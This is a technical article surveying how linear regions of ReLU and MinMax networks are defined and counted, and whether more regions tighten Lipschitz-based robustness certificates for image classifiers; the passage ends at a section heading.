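# Linear regions as a measure of neural network capacity, and whether more of them tighten robustness certificates

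## Linear regions, decision boundaries and robustness certificates

A piecewise-linear neural network computes a continuous function made up of finitely many affine pieces, meaning linear plus a constant. Feedforward networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component in deep learning, are piecewise linear. Such a network divides its input space into linear regions, which are connected parts of the space on each of which it computes a single affine function. The function is flat within each region but can bend where regions meet, so since 2014 researchers have used the number of regions, or region count, to measure a network's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can represent.

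Region counts also appear in research on robustness. Image classifiers often change their prediction when someone alters an image by an amount too small to see. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) set out to explain why certified accuracy, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified, was so low. The best methods with deterministic guarantees at the time reached about 60% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. Earlier work had shown that the classes in such datasets lie far enough apart for perfect certified accuracy to be possible.

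Leino attributes part of the shortfall to piecewise linearity. The usual certificates are smaller than they should be where flat pieces of a decision boundary meet at a corner, and Leino proves that no piecewise-linear network can avoid this entirely. More flat pieces can reduce the error, because enough of them approximate any smooth curve. Leino calls capacity "a bit nebulous" but takes it to correspond to the number of linear regions, so adding capacity is one way to reduce the error. Leino prefers to use smooth activation functions, partly because training encourages a piecewise-linear network to round corners only near its training examples, so new examples may not benefit.

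The capacity remedy works only if the region count measures the kind of capacity that certificates need and extra regions tighten certificates in networks that people actually train. Leino reports a small experiment on the second condition, but it varies the number of neurons and does not count regions.

### How a network becomes piecewise linear

A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number u, and returns max(0, u). *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) calls a ReLU active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, each ReLU either passes on u unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a single affine function. When the input moves far enough to switch one ReLU, the network computes a different affine function. Networks with leaky ReLU, hard tanh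 or maxout behave the same way, but networks with the older sigmoid functions do not, because sigmoids are curved.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a network small enough to write out in full. It has two inputs, x and y, and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) with six ReLUs in two layers. The first layer computes p = max(0, x), q = max(0, y) and r = max(0, −y). Since q − r = y, the second layer can compute a = max(0, y − p), b = max(0, y) and c = max(0, −y). The output is a − b + c.

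| Inputs | Active ReLUs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | q, a, b | 0 |
| x > 0, y > x | p, q, a, b | −x |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | p, q, b | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | p, r, c | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | r, c | −y |
| x > 0, y = 0 | p | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y = 0 | none | 0 |

The seven activity patterns give only three affine functions. The patterns in the last two rows occur only on half-lines, which have no area. The regions in the three rows above them all give −y and together form one 225-degree wedge around the origin.

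Most networks designed for certification use a different activation, MinMax, which sorts neuron outputs in pairs. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, call it MaxMin and treat it as the case of GroupSort with groups of two. Sorting a pair either swaps the two numbers or leaves them in place, so wherever the order of every pair stays fixed, each MinMax layer applies a fixed rearrangement and the network is affine. MinMax networks are therefore piecewise linear too.

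Leino's running example is a MinMax network with two inputs and one sorted pair. It gives class 0 a constant score of zero and class 1 the score max(x₁, x₂). It has two linear regions, one where x₁ is larger and the class 1 score is x₁, and one where x₂ is larger and the score is x₂. A network with three ReLUs can compute the class 1 score as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). In that network, neurons also switch on or off along the line x₂ = 0, although the function does not bend there.

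### Six meanings of "linear region"

Definitions of a linear region differ on whether the line x₂ = 0 counts as a border. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. The last column below gives the number of regions in their six-ReLU network under each definition.

| Name | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs that share one pattern of active neurons | 7 |
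| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension, so not a mere line or point | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece in the most economical division of the space into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with the function affine on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 |
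| Affine region | A largest possible set of full dimension on which the function is affine, in one part or several | 3 |

For any ReLU network, each count in the table is at most as large as the one above it, and Stargalla and colleagues show with examples that each inequality can be strict. In the six-ReLU network, the wedge where the output is −y is not convex, so it must be split into two convex pieces, which brings the third count to four. Earlier versions of the paper gave the top two counts as six and eight. The October 2026 version corrects them to five and seven, which matches the list of patterns above.

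The bottom three definitions give the same count on this network, but another function in the same paper has seven affine regions, eight closed connected ones and nine open connected ones. The known limits on such gaps are weak. The number of open connected regions grows at most like the number of affine regions raised to the power n + 1, where n is the number of inputs, which is in the thousands for an image.

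Closed connected regions can pass through one another, whereas two open connected regions share only boundary points. In the six-ReLU network, for example, the output is zero on the whole line y = 0, so the closed region for the function 0 includes the half-line running right from the origin. That half-line lies inside the region for −y.

The difference has caused errors. One published algorithm is meant to count closed connected regions, but it merges neighbouring activation regions that have the same affine function, which does not in general produce closed connected regions. Papers also use the names differently. Hanin and Rolnick, whose 2019 work on typical region counts many later papers build on, use "activation region" only for full-dimensional ones. In the two 2014 papers that made the measure standard, Pascanu and colleagues use open connected regions, while Montúfar and colleagues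 use closed ones.

From here on, "linear region" means an open connected region unless a different definition appears beside the number. The top two definitions depend on how the network is wired, while the lower four, including this one, depend only on the function it computes. This suits the question about certificates, because a certificate based on a network's output gains nothing from a neuron that switches without bending that output. By this definition, the ReLU and MinMax versions of max(x₁, x₂) both have two linear regions, though the ReLU version has four proper activation regions. Leino does not say which of the six definitions the capacity claim uses.

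### From margin to certificate

A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. In Leino's MinMax example, the boundary is the set where max(x₁, x₂) = 0, which is two half-lines that meet at a right angle at the origin. The classifier predicts class 0 in the quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both negative and class 1 everywhere else.

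The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. A level set is the set of all inputs with a given margin, like a contour line on a map. The true radius of an input is its Euclidean distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

For a network of useful size, computing the true radius exactly is usually out of reach, so efficient methods settle for a certified radius, a distance within which they can prove that the prediction holds. The most successful of these methods rely on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input anywhere in the space. Suppose the network assigns x to class j. Let m be the score of class j minus the highest other score, let K be the Lipschitz constant of m, and let x′ be any input with a different prediction, so that m(x′) ≤ 0. Then

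m(x) ≤ m(x) − m(x′) ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,

and therefore ‖x − x′‖ ≥ m(x) / K.

No input closer to x than m(x) / K can change the prediction, so the margin divided by its Lipschitz constant is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave an early version of this certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and trained networks to enlarge it. Many papers bound the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores instead of the margin's own. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list does, so the radius becomes m(x) / (√2 · L). *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), uses this form. In Leino's example, one of the two scores never changes, so this form would make the radius 29% smaller than necessary.

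A large margin is weak evidence of robustness when K is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. For a ResNet-56, a standard image network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin falls slowly enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

Certified accuracy, the usual score for comparing methods, is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified as robust at a stated radius. Papers also call it verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA). It can understate a network's robustness, because an input may be robust even if the method can't prove it.

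### Two causes of a loose certificate

A certificate is loose when the certified radius is well below the true one. One cause is a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant. Computing this constant exactly is hard, so the standard shortcut is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. For a weight matrix, the constant is its largest singular value. The product, called the layerwise bound, is never too small, but it assumes that every layer can stretch the same change by its maximum amount. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound is also loose because it allows for any activation slope between −1 and 1, while a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

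For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and in Leino's MinMax network the layerwise bound is also exactly 1. In the three-ReLU version, with the weights given above, the bound is about 3.2, so every certified radius is less than a third of what it is in the MinMax network, although the function and its linear regions are identical. Rescaling the neurons could lower the bound, but never to 1. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network uses ReLUs or similar activations, keeps the norm of every layer at or below 1, and has an output of slope 1 almost everywhere, then its output is linear. An inactive ReLU blocks the gradient, whereas MinMax only reorders its inputs and so preserves the gradient's length. When Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks under such norm limits, the ReLUs stayed active most of the time, which preserved their slope but sacrificed nonlinearity.

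How loose the layerwise bound is in practice depends on training. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares the layerwise bound, which is an upper bound on the true constant, with a lower bound computed from a finite sample of inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison for networks they trained with the certificate built into the objective. Their lower bound reached 83% of the layerwise bound on MNIST's handwritten digits, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set with more classes. Knowing the exact constant could have lengthened their certified radii by a factor of at most 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 respectively. For networks with ordinary training, the gap was potentially orders of magnitude.

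The bound can also be too small, which makes the certified radius too large. The usual way of computing a largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the reference code for the same networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

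The other cause of looseness, which remains even when K is exact, is that the level sets may not follow distance to the boundary. The certified radius equals the true radius only if the margin grows at the full rate K with distance. All inputs at distance ε from the boundary would then have the same margin, Kε, and form a level set. The signed distance function achieves this for a two-class boundary. Its value is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that the certificate from this function is exact by construction.

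Leino's example falls short of this ideal only where both coordinates are positive. The nearest boundary point there is the corner at the origin. The input (3, 4) has a true radius of 5, but its margin is 4, so with K = 1 the certified radius is also 4. The inputs in this quadrant at distance 5 lie on a quarter circle, whereas the level set through (3, 4) has the same square corner as the boundary. Over the rest of the plane, the margin equals the distance and the certificate is exact. The three-ReLU version with its layerwise bound would certify a radius of only 1.25 at (3, 4). Most of that loss comes from the bound on K, and changing the shape of the level sets would not recover that part.

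Leino's argument assumes that K is known exactly in order to isolate the second problem, the shape of the level sets, which Leino proposes to address with extra regions. A piecewise-linear function has flat-sided level sets, so it cannot contain the quarter circle. With more regions around the corner, it could replace the single right angle with many slight bends. Nothing rules this out in principle. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that ReLU networks with skip connections and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant, including signed distance functions, as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set. The theorem does not establish how many regions such a network needs or whether training will find it.

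A total count also doesn't show where the regions lie. Bends far from the decision boundary and from any data raise the count without improving certified accuracy. The neurons that supply new bends also add weights to the layerwise bound, so a larger network can gain better-shaped level sets but lose the benefit to a worse K. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which largely favours Lipschitz methods, concedes that raising the capacity of such models "is not trivial" and says that success depends on architectures whose Lipschitz bounds are tight and easy to compute.

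## Theorems on the largest possible number of regions

The theorems that made region counts a standard measure of capacity state or bound the largest number of linear regions a network can have under any choice of weights, given its number of inputs, its number of layers and the width of each layer (the number of neurons in it). Typical networks have far fewer regions than the deep constructions described below, so this maximum is not an estimate of how many regions a trained network will have.

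### One layer of neurons

A ReLU in the first layer switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero. With d inputs, those points form a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1, which is a line when d = 2. A network with a single layer of n neurons therefore has n hyperplanes, which cut the input space into pieces, and the network is affine on each piece. Crossing a hyperplane switches one neuron and changes the slope of the output, unless that neuron's output weight is zero. So each piece is a separate linear region, and the largest possible number of regions is the largest number of pieces into which n hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space.

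In *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) count the pieces into which lines divide a plane. With no lines, there is one piece. If a new line crosses each of m existing lines at a different point, the crossing points divide it into m + 1 segments. Each segment splits an existing piece in two, so the new line adds m + 1 pieces. Three such lines give 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 pieces, and 20 give 211.

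The argument carries over to more dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. The n − 1 older hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each of those pieces splits one existing region. If r(n, d) is the largest possible number of regions, then

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

Starting from r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1, this gives

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and is zero when i is larger than n. Thomas Zaslavsky proved the general theorem behind this formula in 1975.

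A single layer reaches the maximum only if its hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1, so almost any choice of weights for 20 neurons on two inputs gives exactly 211 regions, whatever function the network computes. The region count of a single layer therefore provides almost no information beyond the number of neurons and inputs.

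### Folding

Neurons in the second layer also define hyperplanes, but in the space of the first layer's outputs. If the first layer maps several parts of the input space to the same set of outputs, a second-layer hyperplane that cuts this set cuts every one of those parts. Pascanu and colleagues used this to prove the first lower bound for deep networks, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues strengthened it in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). They compare the effect to a single cut through a folded sheet of paper, which becomes several cuts when the sheet is unfolded.

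With one input, the fold is a sawtooth. Take p neurons that compute

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 2), h₃ = max(0, 2x − 4), and so on,

and combine them with alternating signs as s(x) = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − …

Between 0 and 1 only h₁ is active, and s rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the second neuron becomes active and turns the slope from +1 to −1, so s falls back to 0 at x = 2. There the third neuron turns it upwards again. The function s maps each of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on up to p onto the same interval from 0 to 1. (Apart from a change of scale, these weights are the ones that Nakahara, Koba and Matsushima (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, write out. The offsets printed in the 2014 paper do not match the intervals it lists.)

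The alternating sum is a linear function of the neurons' outputs, so the next layer can include it in its weights. A neuron in that layer that switches at s = 0.3 switches at x = 0.3, 1.7, 2.3, 3.7 and so on, once in every interval. If the next layer also forms a sawtooth, it divides each of the p segments into p smaller ones. After k such layers there are pᵏ segments, made with only k·p neurons.

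For a network with one input and L layers of n neurons, Montúfar and colleagues use every layer except the last to fold the input, then use the last layer to make n cuts in each resulting segment, which gives n^(L−1) · (n + 1) regions. Three layers of four neurons produce 80 regions, compared with 13 for a single layer of 12 neurons.

That construction wastes something. Where x is negative every neuron in the first sawtooth is off, so a whole half-line collapses to a single point that no later layer can cut. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, arranged the neurons so that no piece collapses, which gives n + 1 usable pieces per layer instead of n. Their count matches their upper bound. With one input and at least three neurons in every layer, the maximum is therefore exactly

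(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1),

which is 125 for three layers of four.

With d inputs, the construction folds each coordinate separately. It divides the n neurons of a layer into d groups of ⌊n/d⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and gives each group one coordinate to fold. The layer then lays ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ boxes on top of one another. The last layer cuts the common box with hyperplanes in general position, shrunk so that all their pieces meet the box. Multiplying the factors gives the Montúfar lower bound, which holds when every layer has at least d neurons:

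⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ · r(n_L, d).

The earlier bound of Pascanu and colleagues had ⌊n/d⌋ for each layer without the power of d.

Suppose a network has two inputs and 20 neurons. If the neurons are arranged in two layers of ten, the first layer uses five neurons for each coordinate and folds a 5-by-5 grid of squares onto one square. The second layer cuts that square into 56 pieces with ten lines, so the network has at least 25 × 56 = 1,400 regions. The 2013 bound guarantees only 280. If the neurons are arranged in four layers of five, each of the first three layers uses two neurons for each coordinate, with one left over, and folds four squares onto one. Together, these three layers fold 64 squares onto one. The last layer cuts that square into 16 pieces, so the formula gives 64 × 16 = 1,024 regions.

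Montúfar and colleagues point out that every region in these constructions has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights destroys none of them. The probability that random weights land near such a construction is above zero but may be tiny.

### Upper bounds, and which layout wins

The figures 1,400, for two layers of ten, and 1,024, for four layers of five, are each the count for a particular choice of weights, and another choice may give more regions. They therefore don't establish which layout has the larger maximum. That would require a lower bound on the maximum for one layout that exceeds an upper bound for the other.

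The simplest upper bound is 2ᴺ for N neurons, the number of possible on-off patterns. It is 1,048,576 for all three layouts of 20 neurons, so it does not distinguish between them. A better bound counts regions layer by layer. Inside any region formed by the earlier layers, each new neuron receives an affine function of the input and can switch along at most one hyperplane. A layer of n neurons therefore splits the region into at most r(n, d) pieces. Multiplying these limits across the layers gives upper bounds of 56² = 3,136 regions for two layers of ten and 16⁴ = 65,536 for four layers of five.

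Serra and colleagues tightened this by keeping track of dimension. If only k neurons of a layer are active on some region, the layer's output there varies in at most k dimensions, and later layers can cut it only as they would cut a k-dimensional space. The lost dimensions never come back. Their bound is the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each j_l lies between 0 and the smallest of d, n_l and the earlier differences n₁ − j₁, …, n_{l−1} − j_{l−1}. A narrow layer near the input lowers the bound most. If the first layer has a single neuron, for example, every later cut is parallel to every other. With two inputs and layers of five or ten, the refinement makes no difference, so 3,136 and 65,536 stand. Serra and colleagues count activation regions, but their bounds also hold for linear regions.

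Better constructions raise the lower bounds too. Serra and colleagues found an extra piece per fold, which raises the lower bound for two layers of ten to 6² × 56 = 2,016. Their construction needs layers at least three times as wide as the input, so it doesn't apply to layers of five. For those, the proof in the 2014 paper already contains a stronger bound that uses the spare neuron. With the neurons split into groups of two and three, each of the first three layers folds six rectangles onto one another instead of four squares, giving 6³ × 16 = 3,456 regions. This exceeds the upper bound of 3,136 for two layers of ten, so four layers of five can have more regions than any network with two layers of ten.

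| 20 ReLUs on two inputs | Parameters (one output) | Montúfar formula | Better lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 20 | 81 | 211 | exact | 211 |
| Two layers of 10 | 151 | 1,400 | 2,016 | 3,136 |
| Four layers of 5 | 111 | 1,024 | 3,456 | 65,536 |

The gap in the last row is typical. An overview in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) lists exact maxima for several kinds of single-layer network and for deep ReLU networks with one input, but only upper and lower bounds for most other deep networks.

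Certified networks mostly use MinMax, which these ReLU results do not cover. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) extends the upper bound to any piecewise-linear activation. A MinMax pair changes its behaviour only where its two sums are equal, which gives one hyperplane where two ReLUs would give two. The bound therefore counts n/2 hyperplanes for a MinMax layer of n neurons. With two inputs, twenty MinMax neurons have at most 56 regions in one layer and 256 in two layers of ten. For the same number of neurons, the activation that keeps certificates tight thus has a smaller upper bound on regions than ReLU. The paper's lower bound covers only activations that act on one neuron at a time, so it does not show how close a MinMax network can come to its upper bound.

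Goujon and colleagues also bound the maximum number of regions in terms of depth, width and activation. If all L hidden layers have width W, the number of inputs d is no more than W, and each neuron's activation function has κ pieces, the maximum is at most (κW)^(Ld). Width and activation are in the base, and depth is in the exponent. The number of inputs is also in the exponent, which changes the comparison between deep and shallow networks for images.

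### Inputs the size of an image

The Montúfar bound requires every layer to have at least d neurons, where d is the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and network layers are often narrower than that, in which case the bound does not apply. If the layer width n is at least d but less than 2d, ⌊n/d⌋ equals 1 and the formula counts only the regions made by the last layer. Depth increases the bound only when the layers have at least 6,144 neurons each.

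When n is no larger than d, the sum C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) includes every term and equals 2ⁿ, so a single layer can produce every on-off pattern of its neurons. No arrangement of n neurons can have more regions than patterns, so extra depth cannot raise the maximum. Serra and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total, splitting the neurons over several equal layers lowers the maximum. With 20 neurons and 20 or more inputs, one layer can have 1,048,576 regions. Two layers of ten can have at most 616,666, because wherever some first-layer neurons are off, that layer's output varies in fewer dimensions and the second layer can divide it into fewer regions. Deep networks can still have exponentially many regions in this setting.

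We can learn little about image classification from numbers this large. One layer of 100 neurons on CIFAR-10 images has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 10³⁰, for almost any choice of weights. The training set has only 50,000 images, so nearly all the regions contain none of them. The formulas also count regions across the whole input space, including parts where pixel values would be negative or far above the valid maximum.

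Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at many positions in the image, have lower maxima. Their hyperplanes are usually not in general position, because each neuron depends on only a few pixels. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the exact maximum for one such layer. For example, ten filters that each cover two neighbouring pixels fit in two positions on a row of three pixels, which makes 20 neurons. Twenty fully connected neurons on three inputs would give up to 1,351 regions, but the convolutional formula gives 1,111. The count is lower because the ten planes from each position run parallel to the axis of the pixel that position leaves out, so no three of them can meet at a single point.

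Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, also finds more regions in shallow networks when the total number of neurons is fixed, but for the average count over random weights rather than the maximum. One part of Wang's theorem shows that two layers of n neurons have more regions on average than n layers of two neurons whenever n is at least 9 and there are at least n inputs. Wang also drew 5,000 sets of random weights for each layout of ten neurons on seven inputs. Layers of eight and two averaged about 648 regions, two layers of five averaged 297, and five layers of two averaged 8. The bound of Serra and colleagues would allow 248 in the last case. Narrow layers produce few regions because a ReLU never becomes active if its incoming weights and constant are all negative or zero, which happens more often when it has few incoming weights. If neither neuron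 in a two-neuron layer ever becomes active, the whole network computes a constant.

Shallow networks usually have more weights for the same number of neurons, which could explain the difference. Wang therefore also compared one-input networks with equal numbers of weights and constants, and the shallow ones still had more regions.

### Regions along a straight line

The number of inputs drops out if one counts only the pieces that a straight line passes through. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, bound that count for any activation with K breakpoints, where K is 1 for a ReLU. On a stretch of the line where the previous layer is affine, each neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of position. It can reach each breakpoint at most once, so a layer of n neurons adds at most K·n cuts to the stretch and leaves at most K·n + 1 pieces. Over all layers, the number of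 pieces along the line is at most

(K·n₁ + 1)(K·n₂ + 1) … (K·n_L + 1).

For ReLUs, this is the same as the exact maximum for one input, applied here to a line through the space of images. For a MinMax layer, the one-input case of Goujon and colleagues' formula gives a corresponding factor of n/2 + 1.

The bound also works in reverse. If a network must reproduce a function with Q pieces along some line, the product has to be at least Q. For a fixed total N of neurons the product is largest when all layers are equally wide, so

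N ≥ (L/K) · (Q^(1/L) − 1).

A target with 1,000 pieces along a line needs at least 999 ReLUs in one layer, 62 in two layers or 27 in three. Such arguments are still used. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes counting pieces along a line as a simple and intuitive way to prove that a network must have at least a certain size. In a classifier with two classes, each affine piece of the score difference can change sign only once along a line, so a line that crosses the decision boundary k times must pass through at least k pieces.

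A network needs at least the minimum size to compute a given function, but reaching that size does not guarantee that it can. Three layers of nine ReLUs can compute some functions with 1,000 pieces, but we cannot tell from the bound which ones.

### From region count to capacity

Specifying an arbitrary continuous function of one variable with 1,000 affine pieces takes 2,000 numbers: 999 breakpoints, 1,000 slopes and a starting height. A network with three layers of nine neurons can reach 1,000 regions, but it has only 208 parameters, so it can match only a small subset of these functions. One layer of 1,000 ReLUs can match all of them because its pieces can be set independently.

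Folding produces copies of the same regions. In the network with two layers of ten neurons, the first layer creates a grid of 25 squares, and the second divides each square into the same pattern of 56 regions, mirrored between neighbouring squares. Moving a line in the second layer moves it in all 25 squares. Adding a bend near one stretch of a decision boundary also adds bends in 24 other places, where they may be useless or harmful. Other weights can break the exact symmetry, but the network still has 151 parameters to control 1,400 or more regions.

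Pascanu and colleagues, who introduced the measure, call the region count an upper bound on flexibility. They consider it a good proxy for how well a network can follow a curved class boundary only assuming the network can learn the best slope for every piece. They also think the dependence between pieces is useful, because a deep network with so many independent pieces would badly overfit its training data. Montúfar and colleagues likewise suggest that this dependence may help deep networks handle new examples. The copies produced by folding are most useful when the target function repeats or has a symmetry that the folds can match. Nakahara and colleagues note that later proofs about approximating smooth functions use a similar sawtooth, although region counts do not measure the accuracy of an approximation.

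The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures independence more directly. It is the size of the largest set of points that a network can divide into two classes in every possible way as its weights vary. For deep networks, it is far smaller than the region count, so the weights cannot set the class on every region independently. If they could, one point from each region would form a set that the network could divide in every way, and the VC dimension would be at least the region count. For piecewise-linear networks with W parameters and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension lies between a constant times W·L·log(W/L) and another constant times W·L·log W.

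A network with one input and 20 layers of four ReLUs each can have at most 5²⁰ linear regions, about 95 trillion. It has W = 393 parameters and L = 20 layers, so W·L·log W, which gives the scale of its VC dimension up to an unspecified constant, is about 47,000. Each added layer of four ReLUs multiplies the maximum region count by five, while the VC dimension grows only a little faster than the square of the depth. If the number of parameters is held fixed, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

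The Montúfar bound shows that deep networks can have many more regions per parameter than shallow ones when the number of inputs is small and fixed, but not that they can compute everything a shallow network can. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, restates the bound and wrongly concludes that a deep network is strictly more expressive than a shallow one with equally many parameters. Networks for CIFAR-10 give a counterexample. One layer of 20 neurons has 61,481 parameters, and nine layers of 19 neurons have 61,447. The output of the deep network depends on only 19 weighted sums of the pixels, so however many regions its later layers create, it can't compute a function that depends on 20 independent sums, as the shallow network can.

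Small experiments give mixed evidence on whether more regions help. Montúfar and colleagues trained one layer of 20 units and two layers of ten on the same two-class problem, and the deeper network followed the boundary more closely. With two inputs and one output, it also had nearly twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regions. Wang trained ten-neuron networks to separate two interleaved spirals, using seven features computed from the two coordinates. Among networks with at least 90% accuracy, those with layers of eight and two neurons averaged 564 regions and those with five layers of two averaged 15, so reaching that accuracy on this task did not require the higher count.

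A Lipschitz certificate depends on slope, which region count, parameter count and VC dimension all leave out. If a sawtooth divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 64 equal segments and runs between 0 and 1 on each, its slopes are ±64. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, each tooth can be only 1/64 high. A MinMax network can make such folds without loosening the layerwise bound. To compute |x|, it sorts the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both sets of weights have norm 1, so the bound stays at exactly 1 however often the network folds. Each further fold doubles the number of segments and halves the height of the teeth, so the extra regions make smaller and smaller changes to the margin.

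## Region counts in random and trained networks

The largest region counts come from weights chosen to produce them. The smallest possible count is always one, because a network whose weights are all zero computes a constant. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied where networks with random weights, as they are before training, fall between these extremes, and how far training moves them. Along a straight line through the input space, their random networks had about one region per neuron, regardless of the number of layers, and training on handwritten digits changed that count by only a small factor.

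### Expected counts for random weights

Take a network with one input x and consider a single ReLU in it. Let z(x) be the weighted sum that reaches this neuron, and let b be the threshold, or bias, that z must exceed for the neuron to become active. The neuron switches wherever z(x) = b. When x moves a short distance dx, z moves by |z′(x)|·dx, where z′ is its slope. If b is random with probability density ρ, the chance that z passes b during this movement is ρ(z(x))·|z′(x)|·dx. Adding up these chances along an interval gives

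expected number of switches = ∫ E[ρ(z(x)) · |z′(x)|] dx,

where E is the average over the random weights.

The neuron's layer matters here only through the size and slope of z. With the usual random weights, slopes are about as large in late layers as in early ones, so each neuron contributes roughly the same number of switches. The expected count along a line is then proportional to the total number of neurons, whereas in the folding constructions each layer multiplies the count. A late neuron can switch many times only if z crosses the threshold b repeatedly. This requires either slopes steep enough for z to swing over a wide range, or a b carefully chosen to lie inside the narrow range over which z swings. MinMax folds with a Lipschitz constant of 1 need the carefully chosen threshold, since each fold halves the height of the teeth.

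The formula also applies to networks built for certification. If every layer has a norm of at most 1, the slope of z is at most 1. If the density of the random biases also never exceeds ρ*, each neuron switches at most ρ* times per unit of length on average, at any depth.

Hanin and Rolnick's full theorem covers any number of inputs and any piecewise-linear activation. With d inputs, the borders between regions are surfaces of dimension d − 1, and the theorem gives their expected total area inside any bounded set. For ReLUs, this is a sum over neurons of the integral above, with the length of z's gradient in place of |z′|. Each neuron's integral leaves out inputs where inactive neurons block every path from that neuron to the output. The theorem assumes that the weights have a joint probability density and that any group of biases has one given all the other weights and biases, so it doesn't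 cover networks whose biases are all zero.

A region count proportional to the number of neurons also requires bounded gradients. For standard random weights, Hanin and Rolnick's bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over all layers. That sum is about 0.05 for three layers of 64 neurons and 10 for a hundred layers of ten neurons. The linear rule therefore applies to networks that are much wider than they are deep.

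Goujon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for general piecewise-linear activations, including those that act on several neurons at once, such as MinMax. Under their assumptions, the expected density of regions along a path is at most a scaling factor times the product of depth, width and the number of linear pieces in the activation. Doubling the depth therefore raises this bound as much as doubling the width, whereas their bound on the maximum number of regions has depth in the exponent.

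The folding constructions depend on exact weights, which Hanin and Rolnick illustrate with Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth function. It has 2ⁿ teeth, and a network needs only 3n + 4 neurons to compute it. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared. They show this in a pair of graphs without counts, for one construction and one noise level. The result is compatible with Montúfar and colleagues' observation that a small enough change destroys no region, because the smaller the teeth are, the smaller a change must be to preserve them all.

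### From lines to whole regions

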